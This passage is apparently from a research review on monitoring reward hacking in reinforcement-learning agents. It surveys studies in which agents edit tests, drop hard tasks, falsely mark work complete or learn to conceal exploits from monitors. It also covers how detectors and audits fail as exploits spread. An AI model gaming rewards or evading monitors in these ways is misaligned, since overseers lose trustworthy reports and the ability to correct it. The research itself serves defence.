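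The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, in which they requested the exploit during training and removed the request afterwards. This gave modest protection that varied widely from run to run.

Each setting had only three runs, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes chance features such as the order of the problems. Most runs either stayed almost free of exploitation or jumped to a rate of 40–60%, so a single run could easily have been misleading. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) adds a medical environment that partly rewards agreeing with the patient. It reports that the best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in exploitation.

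### Why accuracy before training can mislead

The later study by the same three researchers, which found that realistic monitors usually failed, used ten seeds and longer training. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even at 70% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors that had scored the same or better before training. A real monitor consistently misses some versions of an exploit, and training reinforces those versions, whereas a monitor with random errors misses all versions equally often. The relevant value of d is therefore the one for the exploits the agent ends up using.

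The probes also differed, which may explain why the early results were better. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of the exploit it was meant to catch, while the later study's standard probe was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on exploits from their own earlier runs, it worked much better.

Their reward values also make hard problems a weak point. A correct answer earned 3 points and valid code another 0.5. With a simulated monitor that was 90% accurate, exploiting earned 0.8 points on average, while honest attempts earned about 1.25, assuming the model solved 35% of problems and allowing for false alarms. By the same arithmetic, exploiting earns more on any problem the model solves less than 20% of the time, so the model can have an incentive to exploit the hardest problems even when honest attempts earn more on average.

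Easier problems did reduce exploitation. With no monitor, every run on the hardest set ended in exploitation, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest. Under the incentive calculation, exploiting an unmonitored channel always yields more reward than honest work, but only by 1 − h, where h is the success rate of honest attempts. The incentive to exploit is therefore weaker when most honest attempts succeed.

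Wong and colleagues combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors, and used a more capable model as the judge. In the medical environment, this lowered exploitation by 22 to 23 points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In another environment, where a model padded biographies with invented facts, the improved judge cut exploitation by 86 points, but the improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the exploits in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

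*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its monitor also reads a coding model's internal activity, but was trained on attempted exploits, including those that failed. When used as a strong penalty, the monitor reduced the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and it stayed accurate as the model changed. The model kept producing honest, correct solutions. However, the monitor was evaluated on new problems with familiar kinds of exploit. Where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the exploits in the evaluation data involved editing them.

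### Benchmarks for detectors

Most detection benchmarks test whether a language model can tell if a record of an agent's behaviour contains an exploit. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents one of the harder ones. It has 517 records of coding work, of which 249 are honest and the rest cover 54 kinds of exploit. A language model wrote the records and software engineers checked them.

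The best model, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it judged one record at a time and 63% when it could compare records in groups of up to ten. F1 scores reflect both missed exploits and false alarms, so they can't be used as values of d. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, raised no false alarms on single records but missed most of the exploits.

Comparing attempts at the same task suits reinforcement learning, since common methods already sample several attempts per task. But comparison helped most when 90% of the attempts in a group were honest and least when only 25% were. Such a detector would therefore work best while an exploit is rare and get worse as the exploit spreads.

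Detectors were also much better at identifying mechanical exploits, such as editing tests, than ones that depend on context, such as using leaked information. They often classified an exploit as acceptable because the user in the record had accepted the result.

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, pooled eleven public datasets and tested inexpensive models as detectors on six of them. The best had an AUROC of 0.962, meaning it would rate a random exploit as more suspicious than a random honest record about 96% of the time. The four strongest detectors did worse on the two datasets of long tasks with software tools, which most resemble the work of coding agents. Their accuracy there was 11 to 16 points lower than on the other datasets, and the share of exploits they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. The datasets differ in other ways too, so length and tool use may not fully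 explain the drop.

The evidence available to a detector matters as well. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected 3,632 exploits from agents that they had told to look for ways round the tests. They set a GPT-5.4 judge to flag 5% of honest records and varied what it could see:

| What the judge saw | Exploits caught | With p = 0, exploiting pays if honest success is below |
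|---|---|---|
| Actions and full reasoning | 82% | 18% |
| Actions, with mentions of exploitation edited out of the reasoning | 62% | 38% |
| Actions only | 44% | 56% |

(The last column applies the incentive sum to their figures and ignores false alarms.)

When exploits are rare, a 5% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged runs are false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 runs contain an exploit, a judge that catches 82% of exploits finds about 16 and also flags 49 of the 980 runs without one. About three quarters of the cases that reach a human reviewer are then false alarms.

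### Asking the agent to check itself

A designer could also ask the agent whether its own plan is an exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* tested this on the loopholes that trained agents had found in SocioHack's simulated rule systems. The model flagged only 37% of them on average, and the rate showed extreme variation between subjects. It was fairly reliable when the legal or ethical problem was explicit, but it tended to miss loopholes that relied on ambiguous procedures or interactions between rules.

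If a detector with d = 0.37 were used as a monitor with p = 0, exploiting would remain profitable on any task with an honest success rate below 63%. Self-critique can detect cruder exploits more reliably, such as the one o3 admitted to when METR asked. But a model that recognises blatant cheating may not see a clever reading of the rules as a violation.

### Honest bugs that look like exploits

Designers who have a second, stricter test can look for answers that pass the ordinary test but fail the strict one. The research group EleutherAI built an environment with both kinds of test for *Investigating reward hacking*. It contains 26 kinds of exploit, each with a verifier (a program that checks answers) that is vulnerable to it, plus one secure verifier. The group measures exploitation by the difference between the rewards from the insecure and secure verifiers.

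That difference also picked up honest mistakes. Some insecure verifiers ran too few tests, so buggy code passed them and then failed the secure one. Many of the apparent exploits in EleutherAI's training run were bugs of this kind. Mistaking them for exploits does little harm when setting the reward, since broken code shouldn't earn full reward either, but it matters more when patching, because designers may look for a trick to forbid when they need a more thorough test.

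An agent's reasoning doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. In a follow-up, EleutherAI trained another model on examples of exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "cheat" or "bypass". At an early stage, the reasoning behind 35 of 56 exploits contained no such word, compared with 32 of 192 later. The early exploits looked accidental, so a monitor that searches for stated intent may miss them when a patch would be most useful.

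Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, tested whether monitors can separate exploits from honest failures. An agent had to check a list of orders against delivery records, and its visible score was the fraction of orders marked complete. It could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking orders complete without checking them. In 60 runs, there were 14 attempts to exploit the score and 35 honest failures:

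| Monitor | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, cautious prompt | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Same model, different prompt | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| More capable model | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Two fixed rules | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Rewording the small model's prompt only traded missed exploits for false alarms. The more capable model made a better trade-off, though the estimate is rough because there were only 14 exploits. The fixed rules did best because Kezendirane had written them for these two exploits.

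### Keeping some monitors out of training

Training an agent against a monitor can teach it to conceal its exploits from that monitor. A common reply is that designers can keep some monitors out of training and use them only for audits. These monitors don't directly deter exploits, but they can reveal ones that the training monitor misses, so designers can repair the environment.

Some evidence supports this use of audits. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which a person working with an automated auditor identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless models. But the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and sabotage is a different problem from reward exploitation.

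Wong and colleagues' results suggest that a separate monitor may not provide an independent check. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. These estimates are very uncertain, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might remain accurate. An audit is more likely to help if it uses different evidence, such as file access logs or a fresh set of tests, than if it gives another language model the same transcript.

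Audits also become less useful if developers discard models that fail and try again. Suppose one candidate in ten is honest, and the audit passes every honest model but misses 10% of the exploiting ones. Of 100 candidates, 10 honest models and 9 exploiting ones pass, so nearly half of the approved models exploit. Developers avoid much of this problem if they instead find and fix the cause of a failed audit.

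### Exploits that the monitor's authors have not seen

Measuring how often a monitor detects kinds of exploit its designers did not know about would settle the dispute. A patching loop needs monitors mainly for these exploits, since designers can often write a simple rule for one they already understand. Most published figures measure performance on an easier task. The Qwen team's monitor, for instance, checks only for patterns already on its list.

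Kezendirane ran a small test of this kind. The agent raised its score by adding irrelevant orders to the list and completing them, an exploit that no prompt or rule mentioned. In 5 runs and then 25 more, the more capable monitor usually described this correctly but never called it manipulation. It still didn't when its instructions defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress. The small model flagged all 25 of the later runs, but its explanations described things that hadn't happened. When it received additional evidence, it also flagged 15 of 25 honest runs that looked similar.

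Quan and colleagues came closer to a general test by training a small detector on five datasets and testing it on the sixth. Its AUROC rose on five of the six datasets but fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on the other. The datasets share several kinds of exploit, so even these results may overstate how well detectors handle new kinds.

In a decisive experiment, one team would plant exploits in training environments without telling a second team, which builds the monitor, what they are. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) records planted exploits automatically by logging each time an agent opens a hidden solution or test file. Every exploit it records is real, but it misses exploits that nobody planted. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 labelled records of agents at work, offers a complementary check because METR has kept about a third of the records unpublished.

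The researchers would train an agent against the monitor and measure the detection rate, d, for each kind of planted exploit before and after training. They would also measure false alarms on honest failures and how often honest work succeeds at each level of difficulty. Patching could rely on the monitor wherever d after training stayed above (1 − h)/(1 + p), with an allowance for false alarms. If d for unfamiliar exploits fell below that threshold on hard tasks, heavier penalties for familiar exploits would not make up for it.
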